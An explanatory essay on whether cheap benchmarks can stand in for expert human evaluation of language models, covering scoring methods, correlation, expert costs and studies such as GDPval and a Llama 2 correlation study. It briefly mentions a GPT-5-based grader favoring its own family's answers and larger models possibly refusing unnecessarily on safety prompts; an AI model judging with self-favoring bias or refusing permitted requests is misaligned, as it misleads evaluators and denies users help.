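# Whether Cheap Benchmarks Can Stand In for Expert Human Evaluation of AI Models

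## The two kinds of evaluation and the question between them

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Anyone who builds, buys or regulates one needs to know how good its replies are. Two common ways to find out are benchmarks and human evaluation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a computer scores the model's replies against stored answers or tests. In human evaluation, people rate, rank or grade the replies, and the average of their verdicts is the model's score. Expert evaluation is human evaluation that needs trained specialists, such as physicians, translators or mathematicians.

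Running a benchmark usually costs less than paying experts to evaluate a model, so researchers have asked whether benchmark scores could serve as a proxy for expert judgment. A proxy is a cheap measurement used in place of an expensive one.

### How a benchmark produces a score

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The metric reduces performance to a single number. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, similarly describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon of interest. In their example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short grade-school math word problems, and the metric is exact match, which checks whether the model's answer equals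 the stored one.

An invented item in that style would read: "A baker fills 14 bags with 6 rolls each and sells 9 of the bags. How many rolls does she have left?" The stored answer is 30. A script extracts the final number from the model's reply and gives 1 if it is 30 and 0 otherwise. A reply that reasons correctly but gets the last multiplication wrong therefore scores 0, while one that reaches 30 by luck scores 1. A reply that ends in "thirty" may also score 0 if the script looks only for digits, which is why Bean and colleagues advise benchmark builders to check their answer-extraction tools for errors and bias.

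*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides benchmarking into selecting the items, scoring each one and aggregating the results. If a model gets 870 of 1,000 problems right, the developer reports 87%. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites work on a "benchmark lottery", in which small changes to the choice of tasks can reorder the methods being compared.

Benchmarks and human evaluation overlap somewhat in practice. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact match for at least part of the scoring, and 40.7% used only exact match. But 17.1% used a language model as a judge, and 13.0% used human ratings. The savings come from automated benchmarks, which *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes as tests that run without direct human intervention once people have chosen the tasks and metrics.

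A benchmark score is a proxy even before anyone compares it with human ratings, because people use it as evidence of a broader ability such as reasoning. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* names two conditions for that inference: the model must not have trained on the benchmark's own items, and it must have learned the concepts those items are meant to test. Whether the score also predicts human judgments is a separate question. A mathematics benchmark with serious flaws might still track human ratings well because bigger and better-trained models do better on both, while a flawless one might not predict at all whether people find a model's career advice useful.

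### What human evaluators do

In pairwise preference, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The best-known source of such judgements from the general public is Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote.

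*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses comparisons because a large and changing crowd is difficult to hold to one grading standard. Raw win rates would favor language models that met weak opponents, so Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired contests. It gives each language model a strength, written ξ, and sets the probability that A beats B at 1/(1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)). Equal strengths give A a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.4 gives it about 60%. Arena chooses the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable and ranks the language models by them on its leaderboard.

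With a rating scale, the judge gives each reply a number instead, say from 1 for useless to 5 for excellent. Some studies mix the two forms. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, had at least three people compare each pair of conversations on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer one model) to 7 (strongly prefer the other), and averaged the numbers. A judge who rates a reply on its own has to rely on a mental standard, which can change. Arena voters make the same kind of absolute judgment when they choose "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, followed votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend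 in 2024. Comparing a rating of 4 out of 5 with a 4 from the year before probably has the same problem.

Rubric grading limits the judge to a list of criteria. For a question about chest pain, a physician might give points if the reply tells the patient to call an ambulance and take points away if it names a wrong dose. Mercor, a company whose APEX benchmark relies on experts in law, medicine, finance and software engineering, contrasts this method with Arena votes, which it says reflect the answers that people liked reading. Mercor has a commercial interest in that contrast, and Chiang and colleagues found that Arena's crowd votes agreed well with those of expert raters. Both could be right, because most people can judge a minestrone recipe, but someone who does not know tax law can only vote for the reply about tax that sounds better.

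Error marking by professionals is the most detailed method. A translator reads a machine translation beside the original, marks each faulty word or phrase, and labels it by type and severity. If a major error adds five points and a minor one adds one, a passage with one major error and two minor ones scores 7, and lower is better. The method is slow, but unlike a preference vote, it records what was wrong.

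### Measuring agreement between two scores

Researchers test whether a benchmark tracks human evaluation by computing the correlation between the two scores across a group of models. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means the scores agree perfectly, as the chosen coefficient defines agreement, a value near 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one falls exactly as the other rises.

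Three correlation coefficients are in common use. Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line when each model's human rating is plotted against its benchmark score. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the models' ranks, so it ignores the distances between scores. Kendall correlation is the share of all model pairs that the benchmark and the human ratings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

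Here are five invented models:

| Model | Benchmark score (%) | Mean human rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2.0 |
| B | 60 | 2.2 |
| C | 75 | 2.5 |
| D | 85 | 3.0 |
| E | 90 | 5.8 |

The models are in the same order in both columns, so Spearman and Kendall are exactly 1. Pearson is only about 0.72 because the gaps between models are not proportional. A and B are 20 points apart on the benchmark but only 0.2 apart in human rating, while D and E are 5 points apart on the benchmark and 2.8 apart in human rating. Someone could rely on the benchmark here to learn which model people like best, but would be badly misled about how much better E is. If the human ratings of C and D were swapped, one of the ten pairs of models would be ordered differently in the two columns, and Spearman would drop to 0.9 and Kendall to 0.8.

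None of these numbers means much unless we know how many models were compared. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a score that ranks them at random has a one-in-24 chance of matching the human ranking perfectly.

The correlation between benchmark and human scores can vary widely within a single study. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) had annotators compare anonymous answers in pairs, then correlated the models' human scores with their results on several Estonian benchmarks. School-style exams had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and a Spearman of 0.85, and word definitions had 0.80 and 0.79. The correlation was only 0.48 for grammar correction and 0.44 for news summarisation. The paper's explanation for the weak correlations is that automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, may miss real differences in quality.

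### A score for a model and a score for an answer

The Estonian correlations have one data point per model, so they are an example of model-level prediction, which means predicting a model's average human rating from its benchmark scores. The benchmark and the human evaluation can use entirely different questions. A model's school exam results might predict how much people like the letters it writes, but they can't be used to judge the quality of a particular letter.

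A response-level score is an automatic score for a single output, which a person can also score for comparison. It comes from an automatic grader, a language model or trained metric that often scores against a rubric. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested several kinds of grader, including reward models, which learn from human comparisons to assign a number to any reply, and ordinary language models told to grade from 1 to 5. The researchers correlated the scores for single replies with the average human rating of those replies.

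A grader that scores individual answers well may not rank models well, and vice versa. If a grader is erratic on single answers but doesn't favor any model, its errors mostly cancel over a thousand answers per model, and the averages put the models in the right order. Another grader might rank each model's answers just as people would but add half a point for a chatty style that only one model has. Its response-level correlation with human scores would be excellent within each model, but it could still rank the models wrongly.

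The amount of evidence differs too. Twenty models with a thousand rated answers each provide 20,000 data points for checking an automatic grader but only 20 for checking a model-level prediction. When the grader is wrong about an answer, a person can read that answer and see why, but a wrong model-level prediction has no single answer behind it to examine.

### The case for prediction and the case against it

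Few people are qualified to judge a difficult answer, and they work slowly and charge for their time. A developer who has to wait weeks for their verdict cannot use it to guide work that changes daily. Automatic scoring has removed that kind of wait before. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* describes how a shared automatic metric let speech and translation researchers test their systems every hour instead of getting results twice a year. Developers also already publish many benchmark scores that could be used to predict expert judgments. According to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), the developers of Qwen3.5 published 40 rows of language benchmark results with that model, and those of Kimi K2.5 published 43. If a formula could use such results to estimate expert judgments well, each new model would need few expert hours or none.

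Human evaluation is what the proxy is supposed to match, and Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue for predicting it from benchmarks, acknowledge that researchers have long treated it as the gold standard. If people notice a quality that the benchmark does not measure, such as tact or a sense of what the user really wanted, the prediction reflects that quality only to the extent that it rises and falls with what the benchmark does measure. Chiang and colleagues point out that most benchmarks use closed questions with known answers, while many of the complex tasks that people bring to a chatbot have no definitive right answer. Checking that the formula still works for a new model requires collecting the human ratings it was meant to replace, because good agreement on earlier models is evidence only about those models.

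### The decisions that depend on it

How accurate a proxy needs to be depends on its use. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and must choose which to keep or develop further. The checkpoints are closely related, the choice recurs often, and the developer can usually correct a mistake after a later test. Developers already rely on benchmarks for much of this selection because they can run them regularly. They have also used human votes to choose between versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena had let a few companies test many private variants and publish only the best, and counted 27 variants from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models.

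Comparing released models is harder because the leading ones are so close together. In the Arena ranking for the second week of November 2026, published in the Chinese technology site ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), the top two models scored 1,526 and 1,522, a gap within the margin of error. The top ten were all within 29 points. The model in 27th place scored 1,482, 44 points behind the leader. On the Elo scale used in chess, that gap means voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time, excluding ties. A proxy would have to be very precise to rank such models as voters do. A buyer may reasonably care more about price than about that ranking.

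Evaluation may also need to show whether a model is safe enough, or good enough, to use at all. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters needs to know whether the letters meet a fixed standard, regardless of whether the model beats a rival. A correlation can't show this. If every human rating in the table above were one point lower, all three coefficients would stay the same, even though every model would be worse. A model that writes one letter with a fatal dose in it would still have an excellent mean rating if its other 999 letters were sound, and no model-level prediction, however accurate, would identify the dangerous letter. A response-level score would give the hospital a chance to catch it before it goes out.

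## How the costs of experts and of benchmarks rise together

The cost of an expert evaluation is the hourly rate multiplied by the hours per judgement, the number of judges per item, the number of items and the number of models. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter version of this calculation to price the labels that researchers need when they check an automatic grader against doctors. In its example, a better choice of texts saves 25 labels, or $1,041.67 at five minutes a label and $500 an hour.

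The five minutes per judgement is an assumption, and the total cost depends heavily on it. In the study that supplied the $500 hourly rate, oncologists spent an average of 46.5 minutes on each patient note. At that pace, the same 25 labels would cost $9,687.50, about nine times the five-minute estimate.

### Hourly rates

Non-specialists can grade a model that makes obvious mistakes. Once it stops making them, the evaluator has to find people who can spot subtler mistakes, and those people charge more.

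Rates for medical annotation can vary widely. For *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019), doctors earned an average of $13.88 an hour to answer questions about clinical trial reports. They took 2.54 minutes per question, so each answer cost 58 cents. For *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023), three Upwork freelancers each rated 150 samples of machine-written medical summaries. Together they cost a little more than $3,700, or about $8 per sample per rater. In *CancerGUIDE* (2025), 13 oncologists read 121 patient notes, which averaged almost 55,000 characters, and recorded the treatment that clinical guidelines recommend. At $500 an hour, each note cost $387.50.

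An oncologist's reading of one note therefore cost about 660 times as much as a doctor's answer did in 2019. The oncologist was paid 36 times as much per hour and took 18 times as long. The jobs are too different for this to show a price trend, and doctors who accept $14 an hour are presumably not board-certified oncologists in the United States. But evaluators whose models are too capable to be tested with short factual questions may have to switch from the doctor's kind of work to the oncologist's.

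The $500 rate deserves some caution too, because it comes from one project. Unell and colleagues write that oncologists' labels can cost up to $500 an hour, and their source is *CancerGUIDE*, which has the same first author. The oncologists in that project were also writing an answer key for a benchmark, and grading models' replies might take more or less time.

Most experts cost less than oncologists. Mercor, the company behind the APEX benchmark, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. Mercor has a reason to quote a high number because it recruits these people, but the figure is close to the roughly $95 an hour that scientists earned for writing the GPQA benchmark in 2023. The calculations below use $100 an hour, a reasonable assumption for a professional with an advanced degree.

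### Time per judgement

Translation has the best data on how long careful grading takes. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) collected error markings for 600 English–Russian translations. Most came from machines, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, and the average score was 9.30 out of 10. The source segments averaged 377 characters. Professional translators took a median of 14 minutes to mark the errors in one segment, while assessors with good English but no training in translation took 5 minutes. Annotators in WMT25, the 2025 edition of an annual translation competition, spent about 68 seconds per segment using a simpler procedure.

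The slower judges found many more errors. A professional translator marked 65.3% of the serious errors that another professional had marked in the same segments, while the competition's annotators marked only 26.6% of them. Part of that gap arose because the professionals all followed the same detailed protocol and the competition used a coarser one. But the untrained assessors also followed the detailed protocol, and they marked 55.7% when they saw two translations of the same text together and 49.8% when they saw one at a time. A judge who spends a minute on a nearly flawless translation will probably miss its few errors.

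Popov and colleagues also worked out what this would cost for 10,000 segments:

| Who marks the errors | Cost per 10,000 segments |
|---|---|
| One professional translator per segment | $48,920 |
| One untrained assessor per segment | $6,500 to $6,865 |
| ORBIT-MC, an automatic grader that merges reports from three language models | $1,720 |
| ORBIT-SC, an automatic grader that calls one language model once | $20 to $385 |

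The professional translators cost 28 times as much as ORBIT-MC, the automatic grader. They would need 3,542 hours for the job, which implies pay of about $14 an hour, while the assessors' total implies $4 an hour. Popov and colleagues describe the professionals' wage as approximately double the assessors', so either the totals include something besides wages or that description is loose. The pay rates are regional, and most of the team works for Yandex, a Russian technology company. At $100 an hour, the professionals would cost $354,200, about 206 times as much as ORBIT-MC. Any quoted saving from automation should therefore include the humans' pay rate.

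The table leaves out recruitment, language tests, training and quality control, which an evaluator has to repeat for most new language pairs. It also prices one translator per segment, but the study used three, which would bring the total to $146,760.

### How many comparisons are enough

The number of items needed depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose experts prefer model A to model B with probability p, ignoring ties. After n independent comparisons, A's observed share of wins will vary around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about √(0.25/n) when p is close to one half.

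To conclude that A is better, by the usual test at the 5% level, the evaluator needs an observed share at least 1.96 standard errors above 0.5. If p itself were exactly that far above 0.5, chance would push the observed share below the line half the time. An evaluator who wants to succeed 80% of the time needs p to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. That makes 2.8 standard errors in all, and 2.8 squared is 7.84. Solving for n gives

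n = 7.84 × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

If each comparison takes one hour and costs $100, the bill looks like this:

| True win rate of the better model | Comparisons needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | $19,600 |
| 55% | 784 | $78,400 |
| 52% | 4,900 | $490,000 |

Detecting a lead half as large costs four times as much. The top two models in the Arena ranking described earlier were four points apart, which means the first would beat the second about 50.6% of the time. Experts would need about 59,000 comparisons to detect that lead, which would cost $5.9 million. Arena can try to detect leads this small because its voters are unpaid.

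Capability raises this cost only indirectly. The cost depends on how close the two models are in quality, and two bad models can be as close as two good ones. When a model is compared with a fixed standard, such as the work of a human professional, a weak model loses so often that a few dozen comparisons are enough to show that it is worse. The cost is highest when the model is about as good as the professional, and it falls again if the model becomes clearly better. Comparing leading models is expensive because several companies release models of similar strength within months of each other, and buyers want to know which is best.

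The formula also assumes that every comparison is independent. If three experts judge the same pair of answers, the second and third add less information than they would by judging new pairs, because all three react to the same strengths and mistakes. An evaluator with a fixed budget who only wants to know which model is better on average usually does best to spend it on more pairs, with fewer experts judging each. Paying several experts to judge each pair is worthwhile when the individual verdicts matter, for instance when researchers will use them to check an automatic grader.

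The last term is the number of models. Comparing each of ten models with one common standard takes ten sets of judgements, while comparing every model with every other takes 45. Either way, each new release needs new judgements, as does each training checkpoint that a developer wants experts to judge. Earlier judgements can be reused only as half of a comparison.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an expert evaluation for OpenAI in which all five terms were large. OpenAI calls GDPval a benchmark, although its main score comes from human graders. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a piece of finished work such as a legal memo, a spreadsheet or an engineering design. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, the "gold subset",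 and used those for its results.

Task writers needed at least four years of experience in their occupation, and they averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task then went through an average of five human reviews. OpenAI hired additional professionals from the same occupations to grade the results, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't report the graders' average experience separately.

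A grader saw the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Style sometimes identified the models, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A comparison took more than an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the grader was new to the task.

OpenAI had each model attempt every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. With 220 tasks, that makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At one hour and $100 per comparison, grading one model would cost $198,000, and grading all seven models in the study would cost almost $1.4 million. Patwardhan and colleagues instead value the experts' time at the median wage for each occupation, about $47 an hour, which would roughly halve these costs. They say this probably underestimates what such experienced people cost.

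Even so, the evaluation can't separate models that are very close. If all 1,980 comparisons were independent, the formula above implies that the evaluation could reliably detect a win rate of 53.1% or more. If the nine comparisons on each task added no information beyond the first, the threshold would be 59.4%. The actual threshold is somewhere between the two. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human professionals, so the leading models had reached the expensive part of the curve.

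The experts often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and they defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two verdicts. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. When other experts reviewed the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of their ratings. They judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, including roughly 3% catastrophic.

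Agreement was highest for the weaker models, because graders could tell their work from a professional's more easily. As models become more capable, graders agree less, so each item needs more of them. If we assume for simplicity that one piece of work is always truly better and that each grader independently picks it with the same probability, 71% agreement means that each grader is right about 82% of the time and a majority of three about 92% of the time. If agreement dropped to 60%, each grader would be right 72% of the time, and an evaluator would need nine graders to do as well as those three.

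OpenAI also built an automatic grader for the gold subset. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the grader's margin over chance was about a quarter smaller than the experts'. The grader runs on GPT-5 and agreed less well with the experts about capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier findings that language models tend to favor their own answers. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some because they needed internet access and others because it handled audio poorly. Patwardhan and colleagues offer the grader because experts are expensive, but they still recommend using experts.

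### Whether checking stays cheaper than solving

Expert evaluation might not keep getting more expensive, because checking work is often quicker than doing it. GDPval partly supports this. On average, a professional needed 404 minutes to complete a gold task, at a cost of $361, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt at it for the first time, at a cost of $86. Graders also work faster when they already know the task, so an evaluator can save time by giving one expert several models' answers to the same task.

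But if grading takes 27% as long as the task, longer tasks still take longer to grade. At that ratio, one grader would need almost 11 hours to grade one answer to a task that takes a professional a 40-hour week. The ratio may not hold, though. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof of any length, and good software tests do something similar for code. A consultant's market forecast is harder to check, because a grader may have to find the sources and rebuild the calculation to know whether the numbers are right.

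Patwardhan and colleagues' estimates show that reviewing and redoing a model's work can take up most of the time it saves. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as a professional. But a professional who reviewed each attempt, and redid the task whenever the model's work was judged worse than the human's, would finish only 1.12 times as fast as someone working without the model. With GPT-4o, whose work was judged worse more often, the professional would be slower than without it. Even if GPT-5's work were always judged better, the 109 minutes of review would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times.

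A language model could also help the grader. Popov and colleagues tried this with 600 further translations. One group of translators marked errors alone, then read a report by ORBIT-MC and marked the same translations again. The number of marked errors rose from 5.60 to 7.04 per segment, and the average accuracy score fell from 76.6 to 72.3. A second group had the reports from the start and marked 6.00 errors per segment. The reports listed 8.09 errors per segment, so the translators clearly did not copy them. But Popov and colleagues published no completion times and did not establish whether the additional errors were real. An assistant that points out more possible errors might well make grading more accurate but also slower, which would not reduce its cost.

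### Who writes the hard questions

Benchmarks avoid the cost of grading by storing the answers in advance. But someone still has to write questions that the best models can't already answer, and as the models improve, fewer people can write them.

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) built GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They recruited 61 people who had or were working towards doctorates, and paid them about $95 an hour on average. Question writers earned bonuses when other experts in the field got their questions right and outsiders got them wrong, which encouraged them to write difficult but fair questions. Experts in the same field answered 65% correctly, or 74% not counting mistakes they later recognized. The outsiders, who were highly educated people from other fields, spent more than half an hour on a typical question with full use of the internet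 and got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Time and a search engine made up for very little of the knowledge the outsiders lacked. On questions like these, an evaluator therefore probably can't save money by replacing experts with cheaper graders and giving them more time.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) went further in the same direction with *Humanity's Last Exam*, gathering 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects from nearly 1,000 contributors. The team rejected questions that leading models could answer and sent the rest to human reviewers. A $500,000 prize fund paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors could also become co-authors, so the prizes understate the value of the work that went into the exam. The team published no score for human experts on the whole exam, and one would be hard to interpret, since nobody is an expert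 in 100 subjects.

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the first version in 2024. Each problem has an answer, usually a number, that a computer can check and that is hard to guess without doing the mathematics. In 2025 Epoch AI invited about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists to compete in teams on 23 of the problems. The average team solved about 19% in four and a half hours, and about 35% were solved by at least one team. The competitors had not written the problems, and few mathematicians know all the fields involved.

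In July 2025, Epoch AI added a harder level, Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems. *Scientific American* reported that mathematicians at a meeting held to write such problems could earn $7,500 for each one that OpenAI's o4-mini model failed to solve. At that price, 50 problems would cost $375,000. At $100 an hour, that would buy 3,750 hours of expert grading, fewer than the GDPval comparisons for two models would take.

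A benchmark builder and an evaluator who wants expert ratings therefore compete for the same scientists, doctors and mathematicians, but the builder pays them only once. The oncologists in *CancerGUIDE* spent about 94 hours on their notes, worth almost $47,000, and the researchers used the answer key from those notes to test eight models. If the oncologists had spent as long on each model's work, the cost would have been about $375,000.

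### Faulty questions

Paying experts once for a benchmark's answers works only if those answers are right, and in difficult subjects they can be as uncertain as any other expert judgement. For *CancerGUIDE*, two oncologists read the same 11 notes, and their treatment choices matched on only about 64% of them.

Checking the answers costs money too, and builders economize on it. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. In 2025 the nonprofit research laboratory FutureHouse examined the exam's chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The translation data showed the same problem. People who have only a few minutes to check difficult material miss many of its errors.

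Spending more on checking does not remove the problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model must fix a real software fault, and automatic tests decide whether the fix works. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 candidate tasks, with three developers per task. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

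OpenAI picked tasks that models failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the other 362. The choice still makes sense. A few bad questions hardly affect the score when models fail most of the benchmark, but once they fail only the last fifth, most of the remaining failures may be the benchmark's fault. The difference between two leading models may then depend on which one happened to match a faulty test.

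FrontierMath also needed repairs. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left Tier 4 with 43 problems instead of 50. Research mathematicians had written these problems, and Epoch AI had good reason to get them right. Questions that are too hard for the best models also seem to be too hard for many of the people who check them. Stronger models can help find errors, since a model that confidently gives a different answer shows the builder where to look. An expert then has to decide which answer is right, which adds to the cost of construction.

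### The cost per model

The cost of testing one model on a benchmark is

F/N + c

where F is the cost of building and repairing the benchmark, N is the number of models that people test on it before it stops being useful, and c is the cost of running it once. For *CancerGUIDE*, with F at about $47,000 in oncologists' time and N at eight, F/N is roughly $5,900. If researchers tested 40 more models, it would fall below $1,000.

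Saturation limits N. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. When GPQA appeared in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39%. Two years later, Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 of the best-checked questions. Tier 4 of FrontierMath took about 14 months to saturate. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication QbitAI, the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

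A benchmark can have a shorter life without a smaller N. If it lasts half as long but developers release models twice as often, the construction cost per model stays the same. A saturated benchmark can also remain useful for smaller and cheaper models that have not caught up. But its builder can no longer spread the construction cost over future leading models, whose human ratings are the most expensive to collect.

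The running cost c used to be so small that people ignored it. It has grown because newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the evaluator pays for every word. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, had spent $2,767 to run OpenAI's o1 reasoning model on seven benchmarks, compared with $109 for the older GPT-4o. Costs also rose on GDPval, where one piece of work cost about 7 cents with GPT-4o and 76 cents with GPT-5, as calculated from the cost ratios that Patwardhan and colleagues published.

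By contrast, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. It therefore keeps getting cheaper to check whether this year's cheap model matches last year's best one, but not to test each new leading model, because each one tends to use more computation than the one before.

The same formula applies to human evaluation, with the experts' grading time included in c. For GDPval, generating GPT-5's 660 pieces of work would cost about $500, and grading them would cost $198,000 at the assumed rate. Evaluating more models would not reduce the grading cost per model. A benchmark's running cost would have to grow several hundredfold to approach that amount, so for most evaluators the larger risk is a high fixed cost per model, F/N. A $375,000 benchmark costs $7,500 per model before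 running costs if it lasts for 50 models, but $75,000 if it saturates after five.

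## How benchmark scores are turned into a predicted human rating

To predict human ratings from benchmark scores, a researcher starts with a calibration set, which is a group of models that have both. The researcher finds a formula that relates these models' ratings to their scores, then applies it to a new model that has only benchmark scores. The formula may be a straight line fitted to one benchmark, or it may give a separate weight to each of several thousand test questions.

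Researchers have compared automatic scores with human ratings of generated text since at least 2000, but mostly for systems far simpler than today's chatbots. In February 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues made this comparison for chatbots, using a calibration set of four models.

### Thirteen thousand samples and four models

All four models came from Meta's Llama 2 family and had 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They were trained on the same amount of text and went through the same kinds of fine-tuning. Schaeffer and colleagues chose a single family so that the models would differ in little except size.

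The prompts covered everyday uses, such as asking for the tallest mountain in the world or for a friendlier way to tell someone to stop parking in the writer's space. For the multi-turn samples, people chatted with each model for 3 to 15 turns. Paid annotators then compared each Llama 2 conversation with one by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model used as the common baseline, on the seven-point preference scale described earlier. The study had 11,291 single-turn samples, 2,081 multi-turn samples and 2,104 annotators.

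Averaging these judgements gave each model 55 human scores, for categories ranging from safety to poetry and job-search advice. Each model also had 160 benchmark scores, many of them from the same benchmark. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, contributed one score for each of its 57 subjects, and the GSM8K math problems contributed four scores under different scoring rules.

Averaging reduced more than 13,000 samples to four numbers per category, one for each model. More annotators would have made those numbers more precise, but getting more than four per category would have required evaluating more models.

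### Which benchmarks followed the ratings

Schaeffer and colleagues correlated every benchmark score with every human score across the four models, and most of the 8,800 correlations were strongly positive. The benchmarks that correlated best with the human ratings included several MMLU subjects, such as nutrition and sociology, and some logic puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, also correlated well. A test of whether a model obeys an instruction that goes against its habits ranked second overall, which makes intuitive sense because people want a chatbot to do what they ask.

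Other benchmarks had little or no relation to the ratings. They included most of SciBench, a set of university science problems, and ETHOS, which tests whether a model can detect hate speech.

Human ratings in two categories, language assistance and open question answering, were uncorrelated with most benchmarks. The result for open question answering surprised Schaeffer and colleagues, because some of their benchmarks consist of open questions. They suggest that both categories may need new benchmarks.

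The correlations were mostly negative in three categories: safety, adversarial harmfulness and adversarial dishonesty. On these prompts, annotators tended to rate models with higher benchmark scores lower relative to GPT-3.5. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the existing safety benchmarks may be poor. Poor safety benchmarks could explain why their own scores don't match safety ratings. But most of the 160 scores measure knowledge and reasoning, and the quality of safety benchmarks doesn't explain why those scores rose as the safety ratings fell. Annotators may also have disliked unnecessary refusals, and the larger models may have refused more often. The averages don't show whether this happened or the more capable models were actually less safe.

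A formula can still use a benchmark that correlates negatively with human ratings by giving it a negative weight. But the correlation may reverse in later models. If a developer trains its next model to be both more capable and safer, a formula fitted to these four models will wrongly predict a drop in safety ratings. Anyone who instead picks a model by its average benchmark score may pick one whose answers to safety prompts people like less.

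### What four models can show

With four models, a Pearson correlation must be above 0.95 or below −0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. If the scores are unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so one in ten will be beyond ±0.9 by chance. The zero correlations are just as uncertain, since an observed value of 0 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.96 to 0.96. Language assistance may well be more predictable than it looks.

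Schaeffer and colleagues also found that every human category was correlated or anticorrelated with at least some benchmarks, which they call promising. But if none of the 160 benchmarks had any relation to a category, about eight would still pass the 0.95 mark by chance. One of the few scores that correlated with the harmlessness ratings came from a chemistry section of the Chinese university entrance exam, which is very likely a coincidence.

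Chance can't so easily explain why most of the correlations were strongly positive. But larger Llama 2 models do better on nearly all of the 160 benchmarks, so the benchmarks are not separate pieces of evidence. If people also prefer the larger models, every benchmark whose scores rise with model size will correlate with the ratings. The study mainly showed that benchmark scores and most human ratings both rose with size in one family of models.

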